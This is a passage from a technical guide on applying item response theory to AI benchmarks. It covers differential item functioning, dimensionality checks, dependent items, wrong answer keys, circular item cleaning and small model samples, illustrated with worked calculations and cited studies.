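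The extra caution on every item raised the models' estimated refusal ability by a median of 1.69 logits. Comparing this estimate with an earlier one for the same model detected 84% of these runs. That check works when the model is supposed to be unchanged, but it can't assess a gain from a new version, because better safety training would also raise the estimate.

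## When one score covers several abilities

A DIF test assumes unidimensionality, meaning that a single ability accounts for the pattern of passes and failures. If a benchmark draws on two abilities, models with the same total score can have different mixtures of them. An older model may owe its score to wide knowledge and a newer one to careful calculation. The two will then differ on many items that work as their writers intended.

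### How a second ability produces DIF

Suppose an item depends on two abilities, θ1 and θ2, so that

logit P(pass) = a1·θ1 + a2·θ2 − b.

An analyst matches older and newer models on θ1 alone. Among models with the same θ1, the newer ones are higher on θ2 by an amount *d*. Subtracting the older models' log-odds from the newer models' gives

[a1·θ1 + a2·(θ2 + d) − b] − [a1·θ1 + a2·θ2 − b] = a2·d.

With a2 = 0.8 and d = 1, the item looks 0.8 logits easier for the newer models. If the older models pass it 50% of the time, the newer ones pass it 69% of the time. With enough models, the item falls into ETS's category C for moderate to large DIF. Nothing is wrong with the item, though, because one equation describes both groups and the shift disappears if the analyst matches the models on both abilities.

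The size of *d* depends on how the two abilities moved together. Suppose that both have a standard deviation of 1 within each group and a correlation of ρ. Then

d = (newer models' gain in θ2) − ρ × (newer models' gain in θ1).

The table shows the result for ρ = 0.9 and a2 = 0.8.

| What improved in the newer models | d | Apparent shift on the item |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities, by 1 | 0.1 | +0.08 logits |
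| Only θ2, by 1 | 1.0 | +0.80 logits |
| Only θ1, by 1 | −0.9 | −0.72 logits |

A high correlation between two abilities therefore prevents false flags only when an update improves both in the usual proportion, which training aimed at one skill may not do.

In practice, analysts match models on a total score that mixes the two abilities. Suppose that all 100 items in a benchmark depend equally on θ1, that 20 also need θ2 with a weight of 0.8, and that newer models are one unit higher on θ2 than older models with the same total. The 20 items will look roughly 0.64 logits too easy for the newer models, and the other 80 about 0.16 too hard. If 50 items need θ2, those 50 will look about 0.4 logits too easy and the other 50 about 0.4 too hard, so neither half stands out. If all 100 need it equally, no item shows DIF and the whole difference counts as a gain in ability. The absence of DIF is therefore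 only weak evidence that a benchmark measures a single ability.

### When the second ability belongs to the construct

Arithmetic problems set in long stories test both skill at arithmetic (θ1) and skill at picking out the relevant numbers from the story (θ2). θ2 is a nuisance if a developer claims that its new model is better at arithmetic, but it is part of the construct if the claim is that the model is better at solving word problems.

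The same choice determines what counts as carrying over. If an update raises only θ2, by one unit, problems with a weight of 0.8 on θ2 become 0.8 logits easier. The gain appears again on new problems with equally long stories but not on bare sums. Both results are correct, so the evaluator has to decide which of the two new sets tests the claim, preferably before seeing any scores.

We can't make this decision from the response matrix alone, or even tell from it whether a second dimension is an ability. If 20 items leaked into some AI models' training data, those models will do unusually well on all 20, and a statistical model with two dimensions may describe this pattern well. Its θ2 would then measure exposure to the leak. Matching the AI models on that θ2 would remove the DIF and so hide the contamination.

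### Checking the number of dimensions

One way to check whether a benchmark measures several abilities is to compute the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of its items. They show how much of the variation lies along each of several independent directions, and they add up to the number of items. A benchmark with 100 items might have eigenvalues of 40, 4 and 1.5, followed by smaller ones. The first direction clearly dominates, but the second is real only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance would produce.

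Parallel analysis checks whether an eigenvalue is larger than chance would produce by comparing it with eigenvalues from random data of the same size. With 100 unrelated items and 1,000 models, the largest random eigenvalue is typically about 1.7, so an observed eigenvalue of 4 is well above the noise. With 50 models, the largest is about 5.8, so an observed eigenvalue of 4 could easily be noise. If some models are near-copies of each other, this comparison understates the noise, because the random data are generated as if every model were independent.

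When items are scored pass or fail, a very easy item and a very hard one can't correlate strongly even if both depend on the same ability. Ordinary correlations can therefore produce a spurious dimension that only separates easy items from hard ones. To avoid this, analysts often use tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the continuous tendencies behind the passes and failures are related.

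Another check is to compare how well one-dimensional and multidimensional models predict responses hidden during fitting, as the HarmBench audit did. Adding dimensions never worsens the fit to the visible responses, but it improves predictions of the hidden ones only if the added dimensions capture a pattern that recurs. A large response matrix can make even a tiny improvement statistically significant, so the size of the improvement matters more than its p-value.

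A bifactor model gives every item a weight on one general factor and on one narrower factor, which it shares with a group of similar items. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, write it as

P(pass) = σ(a0·θ0 + ak·θk − b),

where θ0 is the general factor and θk is specific to benchmark *k*. This is the two-ability equation from above, with θk in the place of θ2. It lets an analyst estimate how much of a difference between models is general and how much is confined to one benchmark.

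"General" means different things in "general factor" and "general gain". A general factor spans many benchmarks, while the construct behind a general gain can be narrow. If that construct is geometry, an improvement confined to geometry is a general gain even though the general factor has not changed.

### Evidence for one dominant ability

In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) give a reason to expect one ability to dominate in language models. Unlike people, language models all start with the same training task, predicting text from the internet, and they hypothesize that skill at this task outweighs whatever later training adds.

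Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue's evidence is indirect. They developed a method that looks for faulty items by checking whether models that pass one item also tend to pass the others. On three AI datasets, it ranked a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspicious than a sound one 86% to 91% of the time. For the method to work this well, most items must rank the models in broadly the same order, as they would if they measured a single ability. However, several positively correlated abilities would produce a similar pattern. They warn that the method may flag too many items on a strongly multidimensional test.

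Short versions of benchmarks seem to rank models in nearly the same order as the full versions. In *ZipBench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built compact versions of more than 100 benchmarks. For models they had not used to build them, scores on the compact and full versions had an average rank correlation of about 0.98. For MMLU, 446 of the 14,042 items were enough for a correlation of 0.99.

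This shows that many items are redundant, not that they measure one ability. *ZipBench* describes each item with several numbers, groups similar items, and keeps one from each group, weighted by the group's size. If a benchmark were 70% algebra and 30% geometry, a short version that kept those proportions would preserve the ranking even if the two skills were unrelated.

Predicting results on other tasks is a more demanding test. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the WILD dataset, which contains 65 models' responses to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They fitted a statistical model with a general factor and three narrower ones to the responses of 55 models. They then predicted how the other ten would do on 112 tasks, without using any of those ten models' answers to those tasks. The average error was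 under 7 percentage points after each of the ten had answered 16 items chosen to suit it, and under 6 after 128 items.

So few items could not have predicted performance on so many tasks if each task needed its own ability. A single ability also predicted well, and with a fixed selection of fewer than about 32 items, it did about as well as the general factor and the three narrower factors combined. The narrower factors helped more when the researchers sampled more items from a wider range of tasks.

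However, Krumdick and colleagues divided the models at random, so the ten new models resembled the 55 old ones. They also excluded models built for explicit reasoning from the main analysis. A new training method that changed the usual relation between skills could make the predictions worse, and attribution is most difficult for updates of that kind.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide more support in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and tested, for each pair of benchmarks, whether one shared ability predicted hidden responses as well as two separate ones. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, using separate abilities improved AUC by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks.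 The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" therefore didn't correspond to separate abilities in these models. The improvement was larger, at 0.062, between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks.

### Evidence against a single ability

*AI Cartography* compared six possible structures using the results of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In the table, a lower RMSEA means that a structure reproduces the correlations between items more closely, and a higher AUC means that it predicts hidden responses better.

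| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark abilities that correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: one general factor and unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

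A model with a single ability predicts quite well here, but it puts 10% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5% for the bifactor model. A model with unrelated abilities predicts equally well within each benchmark but does not explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together. The models with freely correlated factors reproduced the correlations well but predicted badly, so analysts should not rely on one criterion.

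Hardy and colleagues conclude that there is a strong general factor but that the assumption of a single ability is untenable. Their evidence for more than one ability is stronger than their evidence for any particular list of abilities. When they assigned items to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well, so some of the bifactor model's success comes from its flexibility. Every structure also left some items more closely related than it could explain.

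MMLU provides only weak evidence against using a single score. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used 1,000 open models and divided the items into STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and all others. Ability in the two parts had an estimated correlation of 0.965. Estimating two abilities per model predicted hidden responses significantly better than estimating one, but the total improvement was 243.6 units of log-likelihood over 703,696 responses, or about 0.00035 per response. On HarmBench, the improvement from one dimension to three was nearly 200 times as large.

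They also examined whether the same features of the text make items hard in both parts of MMLU. Of nine features, only the density of named entities, such as people and places, had a clearly different effect in the two parts after all their corrections. STEM items with more named entities tended to be harder, but entity density had no relation to difficulty in the other items. Together, the nine features explained only about 7% of the variation in difficulty in STEM and 4% outside it.

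Showing that items are hard for different reasons doesn't establish that they measure different abilities. Physics items may be hard because they need long calculations and history items because they ask for obscure facts, yet the same models may do well on both. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that their result concerns the items and doesn't prove that a single ability score is misleading. Their main conclusion, that MMLU primarily measures factual retrieval rather than reasoning, therefore goes further than the evidence.

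Their comparison of model families is closer to a DIF analyst's problem. With Llama models as the reference group, between 30% and 45% of MMLU items showed at least slight to moderate DIF for the Mixtral, Solar and Yi families. The share was 7 to 8 percentage points higher among STEM items. The derivation above predicts this kind of excess. Because 78% of the items are outside STEM, the matching score mostly reflects non-STEM ability, and families that differ in STEM ability will still differ on STEM items after matching. But many non-STEM items also showed DIF, so the split between STEM and non-STEM ability explains only a small part of the DIF.

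A second dimension can also come from the scoring method, as may have happened with the eight safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues examined why pairs of their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks ranked models alike. When they distinguished only between scoring by a language-model judge and all other scoring, a shared scoring method strongly predicted similarity (coefficient 0.526), while a shared concept did not (−0.058). When they also separated multiple-choice from exact-match scoring, a shared concept did predict similarity (0.138), though less strongly than a shared format (0.275).

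The coefficients are somewhat uncertain because what a benchmark measures overlaps with how it is scored. Refusal benchmarks with free-form answers use a judge, for example, so a regression can't easily separate a tendency to refuse from an ability to satisfy the judge. One refusal benchmark has a multiple-choice version, which helps separate the two. It ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judged refusal tests. Similarly, the race and gender versions of one bias benchmark ranked models more alike than different benchmarks of gender bias did.

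The ability to please a judge is a nuisance under almost any claim about a model. A DIF analysis within one benchmark may miss it because the same judge scores every item. If an update raises scores on two benchmarks that share a judge, the second gain is weak confirmation of the first.

### Is a strong general factor enough?

The narrower factors are mostly too small to matter when ranking models that are far apart. In *AI Cartography*, the order of models on the general factor had a correlation of 0.86 with their order on the leaderboard, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other.

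The agreement did not hold at the very top, where only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor. The narrower factors may not explain all of this disagreement, because the estimates also accounted for each model's size, type of tuning and contributor. Still, the disagreement fits the finding that leads of less than a point often reversed when researchers kept only the items with little DIF between families.

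A general factor looks strongest when the models differ greatly in ability. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of a general factor with a standard deviation of 1 and a specific factor with a standard deviation of 0.3. The general factor then accounts for 92% of the variance in scores. On the same benchmark, it accounts for only half the variance among a few leading models whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 0.3. Paquin and Jain found a correlation of 0.965 across models ranging from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, so we can infer little from it about two consecutive versions of one large model.

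The reply fails when the aim is to attribute a gain, even if the general factor accounts for nearly all the variance between models. Suppose an update raises the score by 0.4 logits, from 50% to about 60%. Either the general factor or the specific factor may have risen by 0.4, and the score would be the same. Other benchmarks that depend on the general factor should improve only if that factor rose. Its share of the variance describes how existing models differ from one another, but an update can move a model in a direction in which the others hardly vary.

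The regressions in *AI Cartography* suggest that model size and instruction tuning affect different factors. Models with ten times as many parameters were about 1.05 units higher on the general factor and nearly unchanged (−0.08) on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions. Models that the leaderboard listed as using a chat template, which often indicates instruction tuning, were 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and slightly lower (−0.22) on the general one. They were also 1.03 units lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, though that estimate varied more. These are associations between public models that differ in many other ways, but they show how a larger model and a better-tuned one could both improve on IFEval, while only the larger one would be expected to improve on most other tests.

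MMLU has similar exceptions. Standardized STEM and non-STEM abilities were within 0.25 of each other for 83.5% of the models Paquin and Jain analyzed, but Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 higher than its non-STEM ability. A single score describes most of the models well, but it would misrepresent an update that turned a typical model into one like Qwen2-72B.

Prediction from a few abilities has the same limitation. An average error of 6 or 7 points across 112 tasks is impressive, but it is larger than many of the gains that developers report. Errors for two versions of a model may partly cancel when an evaluator subtracts one prediction from the other, but not if the update affected a skill outside those abilities. An evaluator can test for the change more directly by giving both versions some items that need only θ1 and others that need both θ1 and θ2. If only θ2 improved, scores will rise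 only on the items that need both.

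## When items depend on one another or are faulty

Suppose a reading benchmark asks ten questions about each of 100 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably fail several of its questions, so ten failures on one passage are weaker evidence of low ability than ten failures on ten different passages. IRT assumes local independence, which means that once a model's ability is fixed, passing one item doesn't change its chance of passing another. Under this assumption, a model with a 60% chance of passing each of two items should pass both 36% of the time. But if both answers depend entirely on understanding the same passage, it could pass both as often as 60% of the time.

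In psychometrics, a testlet is a group of items that share a passage or figure. AI benchmarks also contain near-duplicates and items generated from one template. If a piece of code doesn't compile, every test run on it fails, so coding benchmarks often give credit for a task only if the code passes every test. When a judge marks a long answer against a rubric, a list of separate criteria, the score on every criterion depends on the same answer. Some items rely on the text of another item. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports an econometrics item in MMLU that asks about the situation in "question 21", which the models aren't given.

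### Measuring dependence with Q3

Q3, a statistic introduced by the psychometrician Wendy Yen, measures how strongly results on two items are correlated after accounting for ability. The analyst fits an IRT model and, for each item, subtracts each test taker's predicted chance of passing from its actual result (1 or 0) to get a residual. Q3 is the correlation between the two items' residuals. In this invented example, six AI models take three equally difficult items.

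| AI model | Predicted chance | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | fail (−0.2) | fail (−0.2) | fail (−0.2) |
| B | 0.4 | pass (+0.6) | pass (+0.6) | fail (−0.4) |
| C | 0.5 | fail (−0.5) | fail (−0.5) | fail (−0.5) |
| D | 0.5 | pass (+0.5) | pass (+0.5) | pass (+0.5) |
| E | 0.6 | fail (−0.6) | pass (+0.4) | pass (+0.4) |
| F | 0.8 | pass (+0.2) | pass (+0.2) | pass (+0.2) |

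Q3 is 0.64 for items 1 and 2 and 0.09 for items 1 and 3, so items 1 and 2 may share a passage or a template.

A common rule flags a pair if its Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average for all pairs. Six models are far too few for this, and even 100 give Q3 a standard error of about 0.1. A benchmark of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so with 100 models the rule would flag about 11,000 of them by chance alone. A low Q3 doesn't guarantee independence either (*The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook*, 2025). For example, a very large cluster can pull the ability estimate towards itself, which leaves little dependence in the residuals.

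*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that about 1% of item pairs exceeded 0.20 on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and 0.2% on GSM8K. It concludes that local independence holds reasonably well on these benchmarks. But the share of pairs above 0.20 is a poor guide to how many items depend on one another. In the reading benchmark above, every item belongs to a cluster of ten, yet only 0.9% of all pairs share a passage. So 1% could mean a few scattered duplicates or a benchmark made up entirely of clusters, and we would need to know how the flagged pairs group together to tell which.

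*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) calculated Q3 between pairs of rubric lines, treating 48 answers to each prompt, rather than 48 AI models, as the test takers. Among the most similarly worded pairs, 18.5% showed strong positive dependence, compared with 11.2% in data simulated without dependence. Among the least similar pairs, both figures were 3.7%. The excess therefore came mainly from lines with nearly the same requirement.

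This result doesn't show that an evaluator can safely pool rubric lines from many prompts, because Yazdani and colleagues estimated the quality of each answer separately. Anything that helped or hurt a whole answer therefore counted as that answer's "ability". When an evaluator instead measures an AI model's ability across prompts, one unlucky answer lowers the model's results on all the lines for that prompt. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure systems this way in *CalibratedRubric*, assuming local independence and leaving Q3 to future work. They compute confidence intervals by resampling lines within each prompt, so the intervals don't account for luck that affects all the lines on one answer.

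### How many independent items a pool is worth

If a pool has *m* items per cluster and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, its design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. With 1,000 items in clusters of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 within clusters, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the pool is as informative as about 270 independent items. Standard errors are about 1.9 (√3.7) times as large as they would be without clustering.

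A larger standard error can undermine a claim about a gain. In an earlier example, an update gained 5 points on 1,000 items, with a standard error of 1.2. With a design effect of 3.7, the standard error is 2.3, so the gain is only just significant. The standard error of the difference between gains on an old and a fresh set rises from 1.7 to 3.3, so the evaluator can no longer reliably tell whether a 5-point gain carried over in full or vanished. Distinguishing a gain of 5 points from a gain of 3 would take about 21,000 items per set instead of nearly 6,000.

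For a gain, ρ must be the correlation between *changes* on items in the same cluster, which may differ from the correlation between scores. If a passage is hard for both the old and the new version, its difficulty cancels when we subtract one score from the other. But if the new version trained on the passage, or learned how to handle a template, all ten items may improve together. Clustering therefore reduces the precision of an estimated gain most when the gain is item-specific.

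Adding items to the same clusters hardly helps. Expanding each of the 100 clusters from 10 items to 100 would give a pool of 10,000 items, equivalent to only about 326 independent items. However many items are added, the equivalent number cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, or 333. A program that generates thousands of variants from a few dozen original problems is limited in the same way.

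Real adjustments can be larger than in this example. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for clusters made standard errors up to three times as large, a design effect of nine. Safety prompts often come from templates and paraphrase families too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates a design effect of 3.4 for families of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1. With that design effect, ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100 would take roughly 1,000 prompts instead of 299.

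Evaluators can account for clusters by resampling them whole. The software package *evalci* (2026) does this by repeatedly drawing clusters at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty. For small benchmarks, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on the usual clustered standard errors and proposes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own pass rate. Both methods require knowing which items belong together. Items that share a passage are easy to group, but a benchmark assembled from several sources may not record which items came from the same template.

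### Inflated discrimination and clusters that look like DIF

If half the items in a test come from one template, the ability estimate partly measures skill with the template. Success on those items correlates strongly with the estimate because they helped produce it, so their estimated discrimination is too high. An analyst who keeps the most discriminating items for a shorter test may end up with many versions of one question. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, which deals with testlets (groups of related items), cites research showing that ignoring the grouping also biases difficulty estimates and exaggerates the precision of ability estimates.

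A cluster of questions about the same passage can also look like DIF. If the newer models trained on the passage, a DIF analysis might flag all ten of its questions, but the flags would be evidence of one leak rather than ten separate problems. It is as if the cluster also measured a small second ability on which the newer models are stronger.

This can happen without a leak. Suppose each AI model's performance on a passage differs from what its overall ability predicts, with a standard deviation of 1 logit, for reasons unrelated to its training date. With 20 older and 20 newer models, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.32 logits. On about five of the 100 passages, the newer models will appear at least 0.62 logits stronger or weaker on all ten questions at once. Clustering makes false flags appear in groups, though no more often on any single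 item, and an analyst could easily mistake these groups for a meaningful pattern.

One remedy is to treat the ten questions as a single item scored from 0 to 10 and test that item for DIF. This hides which question changed, but it stops one passage from counting ten times. For near-duplicates, keeping one copy may be enough.

A high Q3 doesn't prove that two items are duplicates. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* describes a questionnaire for women with breast cancer in which the most dependent pair of items asked about numbness at rest and numbness during activity. Their adjusted Q3 was 0.70, but the developers kept both because they ask about different things.

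Dependence doesn't always distort item parameters much. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting*, which combined ten medical questionnaires, found that 10% of item pairs had a Q3 beyond ±0.25. Removing the items flagged most often barely changed the other items' parameters, and the old and new values correlated above 0.99. Ignoring dependence can still make the estimate of a gain look more precise than it is.

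### Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions

Better models are more likely to fail an item whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys. An older model passes 80% of the sound items and 15% of the faulty ones, and a newer model passes 90% and 5%. The measured gain is 9 points instead of 10. If the older model memorized the 50 wrong answers, its score would rise by about 4 points without any improvement on the sound items.

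Truong and colleagues look for faulty items much as Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue did, by flagging those whose results correlate weakly or negatively with the rest. They start from the common practice of summarizing an AI model by its average score. They show that if this score captures all the information about ability, the Rasch model must hold, and results on any two items should be positively correlated.

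They applied this method to nine benchmarks, with between 40 and 91 models on each, and had people with relevant expertise review the 50 most suspicious items per benchmark. Reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%) on one benchmark and in a smaller share on the others. Some medical questions referred to missing images, and in one Thai exam question, text-recognition software had misread a seven as a three.

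The 84% would be easier to interpret if the reviewers had also checked unflagged items from the same benchmarks. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, flagged or not, about 30% had a fault by the study's broad definition. Most of those faults were in the automatic grading, which rejected "$7.00" when the key was "7". A newer model that stopped writing the decimals would score higher without being better at arithmetic, and that gain would carry over to new items scored by the same grader.

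Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested a more direct way to find wrong keys in May 2026. They used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some were ordinary multiple-choice tests, and others asked which of several answers to a prompt was best. Their four-parameter IRT model adds a ceiling *d* to the three-parameter one:

P(pass) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

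They fitted each item once with d = 1, so that the probability of matching the answer key rises towards 1 as ability grows, and once with d = 0, so that it falls towards 0. If the falling curve fits better, strong models tend to give a different answer from the key, and the item is flagged for review.

This method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, given other models' arguments for and against each key, labelled the key wrong in 95% of the 200 most suspicious items, leaving aside those with no clear best answer. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes marked a key as correct when the question had no clear answer. They don't report an agreement rate with independent experts, so the 95% isn't comparable with the 84% from Truong and colleagues. Simply counting how often the ten strongest models rejected the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

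The method can also flag sound items. It flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, whose keys Land and Bikel assumed to be correct because experts had written and checked them. On these items, weak models guessed, while strong models converged on the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong key would produce the same pattern in the response matrix.

Faults can spread when one benchmark borrows from another. One GSM8K problem is to find how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer key says 150, but the correct answer is 240. A later multiple-choice version copied the key and left 240 out of the options. Faults can also spread within a benchmark. RM-Bench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers, presents each original pair of answers in several styles, so one wrong label makes several related items wrong.

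Evaluators can also use wrong answer keys to look for contamination. On the suspected mislabels in the preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks. Either way, its scores on them may be high partly because it matches wrong labels.

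### Items that every model passes or fails

An item that every model passes or every model fails doesn't help rank the models. Such items also shrink the reported gain. If all models pass 40% of the items, a gain of 10 points on the rest is only 6 points overall. Items that nearly every model passes have a similar effect.

*Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41,871 items from 11 capability benchmarks and found that few had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities above 3.0. On an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, raising ability from 3 to 4 increases the chance of a pass only from 88% to 95%. The exact difficulty and ability estimates are doubtful, because the paper estimated four properties of every item from the results of just 12 models. But those models are now old, so the items are probably even less informative for current ones.

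Items that every model fails are worth checking by hand, because the detectors described above can't assess items on which the models' results don't vary. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer. On 27 of them, that answer differed from the answer key. Land and Bikel read these 27 items and judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to have no clearly better answer.

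On a hard mathematics benchmark, by contrast, an item that every model fails may be sound and may be the first to show a future improvement. Items that every model passes can also be useful, because they can reveal that an update has made a model worse.

### Circular cleaning

If items fail to fit because they measure something else, it is circular to delete them all and then cite the improved fit as evidence of a better benchmark.

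Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 80 algebra items and 20 geometry items. Results on two items have a correlation of 0.3 if they share a topic and 0.05 if they don't. An algebra item's average correlation with all the other items is then 0.25, and a geometry item's is 0.10. Deleting the 20 items with the lowest averages removes all the geometry. The average correlation in the pool rises from 0.22 to 0.30, so the benchmark looks more consistent, but it now measures only algebra. Before the deletion, an update that added 10 points on algebra alone would raise the score by 8 points, and one that added 10 points on geometry alone would raise it by 2. After the deletion, the first would raise it by 10 and the second would have no effect. Checking the remaining items on a new group of models wouldn't reveal the problem, because algebra items would correlate well for those models too.

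Truong and colleagues list "construct-narrowing" among the known risks of selecting items by their average correlation, and acknowledge that sound items can correlate negatively when a benchmark measures several abilities. Land and Bikel's method is partly circular too. They estimated the models' abilities using only the 16,300 items that agreed well enough with the overall ranking in their part of the benchmark, then judged every item, including the 2,864 they had left out, against those estimates.

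Land and Bikel's results also show why poor fit alone is a bad reason to delete an item. Their test for wrong keys flagged only about 30% of the 2,864 items that they had left out. Deleting all of these items would have removed more than two unflagged items for every flagged one. They treat a flag as a reason to review an item rather than relabel it.

Cleaning can also distort a claim about gains. If an evaluator keeps deleting items that show DIF between older and newer models until no such items remain, the final pool's lack of DIF is not evidence that the gain is general. Deleting items because the strongest models' answers differ from the key favours those models whenever the key was right. It is safer to delete an item only for a fault that a reviewer can identify in its text, key or grading, and to report the gain with and without the deleted items.

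Reviewers may still disagree about what counts as a fault. One of the Thai exam questions that Truong and colleagues classed as invalid concerns a doctor who is running to an emergency when the national anthem starts. The keyed answer is to keep running, but by a route where nobody can see the doctor. As a test of logical reasoning, the question is faulty because it has no objectively correct answer. If the benchmark is also meant to measure knowledge of Thai social norms, deleting the question would remove part of the construct.

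## When the test takers are few and related

Psychometricians developed most of these methods for tests with thousands of pupils and a few dozen items. Benchmarks usually have more items than test takers. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab describes a response matrix for the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench with results for 72 models on 1,055 problems.

The shape matters because we need responses from many test takers to learn about an item, and responses to many items to learn about a test taker. If *N* test takers of known ability pass an item about half the time, the estimate of its difficulty has a standard error of roughly 2/√N logits. Similarly, if a test taker has about a 50% chance of passing each of *n* items of known difficulty, the estimate of their ability has a standard error of roughly 2/√n logits. The table applies these formulas to an invented school test and an invented benchmark.

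| | School test | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Test takers | 5,000 | 50 |
| Items | 40 | 5,000 |
| Standard error of one taker's ability | 0.32 logits | 0.03 logits |
| Standard error of one item's difficulty | 0.03 logits | 0.28 logits |

The benchmark estimates each model's ability precisely but each item's difficulty poorly. That is fine for ranking models, but detecting DIF depends on the item estimates. If 25 of the 50 models are older and 25 are newer, the difference between an item's difficulty in the two groups has a standard error of 0.57 logits. The difference would have to exceed 1.1 logits to be statistically significant, while ETS counts 0.64 as moderate to large. Adding another 5,000 items wouldn't reduce the standard error, and the analyst would have to correct for twice as many significance tests.

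Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, notes that some researchers accept 200 test takers for the two-parameter model while others require 500. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) also cites 500 test takers, with 20 items, as the level above which estimates become more accurate. A rough calculation, assuming known and normally distributed abilities with a standard deviation of 1, gives the estimate of a true discrimination of 1 a standard error of about 0.12 with 500 test takers, 0.19 with 200 and 0.37 with 50. With 50 models, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7.

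### No defined population

A school testing organization can define its population, such as all 14-year-olds in a country, and draw a sample from it. No comparable list of AI models exists to sample from. A public leaderboard contains whatever models companies and hobbyists chose to submit. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of its textbook, warns that the choice of models shapes the ability scale.

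Many IRT programs assume that abilities follow a normal distribution, but Zhou and colleagues note that this is not always true of AI models. Suppose half the models in a matrix are small, with θ = −2, and half are large, with θ = +2. On a multiple-choice item with four options, the small models pass 30% of the time and the large ones 88%. A two-parameter curve with discrimination 0.71 and difficulty −0.81 fits both pass rates exactly. So does a three-parameter curve with a guessing floor of 0.25, discrimination 1.07 and difficulty 0.46. At θ = 0, the first curve predicts a pass rate of 64% and the second 53%, but there are no models at θ = 0 to show which is right. If a new group of models falls in that gap, an item could seem to have DIF only because the analyst chose the wrong curve.

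It is also unclear what counts as one test taker. A model's pass rate can change with the prompt, the tools or the sampling temperature. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, point out that human testing and AI benchmarking both began with the assumption that ability stays fixed during an evaluation. Developers may now update a system every week, so an estimate can be out of date by the time it appears. For a DIF analysis, the evaluator should at least run both groups with the same settings. If only the newer models had a calculator, the items with long calculations would show DIF caused by the calculator.

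### A simulation with 18,000 conditions

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how much these differences from human testing matter. They used simulated data because nobody knows the true difficulty of an item in a real benchmark. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and used them to generate response matrices under three common IRT models. They then compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulation conditions.

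Two of the tools are classical. Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the item properties that make the responses most probable, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws thousands of plausible sets of abilities and item properties, whose spread shows the uncertainty. The other two are designed for larger datasets. Variational inference approximates the uncertainty with a simpler description that a computer can fit quickly. Zhou and colleagues' neural pseudo-Siamese estimator uses one neural network for the models and another for the items.

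Jiang and colleagues compared the tools on whether they could finish the computation and how reliably they ranked models, predicted performance and estimated item properties. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could produce unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. This is a problem because evaluators are most likely to need a faster method when they have thousands of items and a few dozen models.

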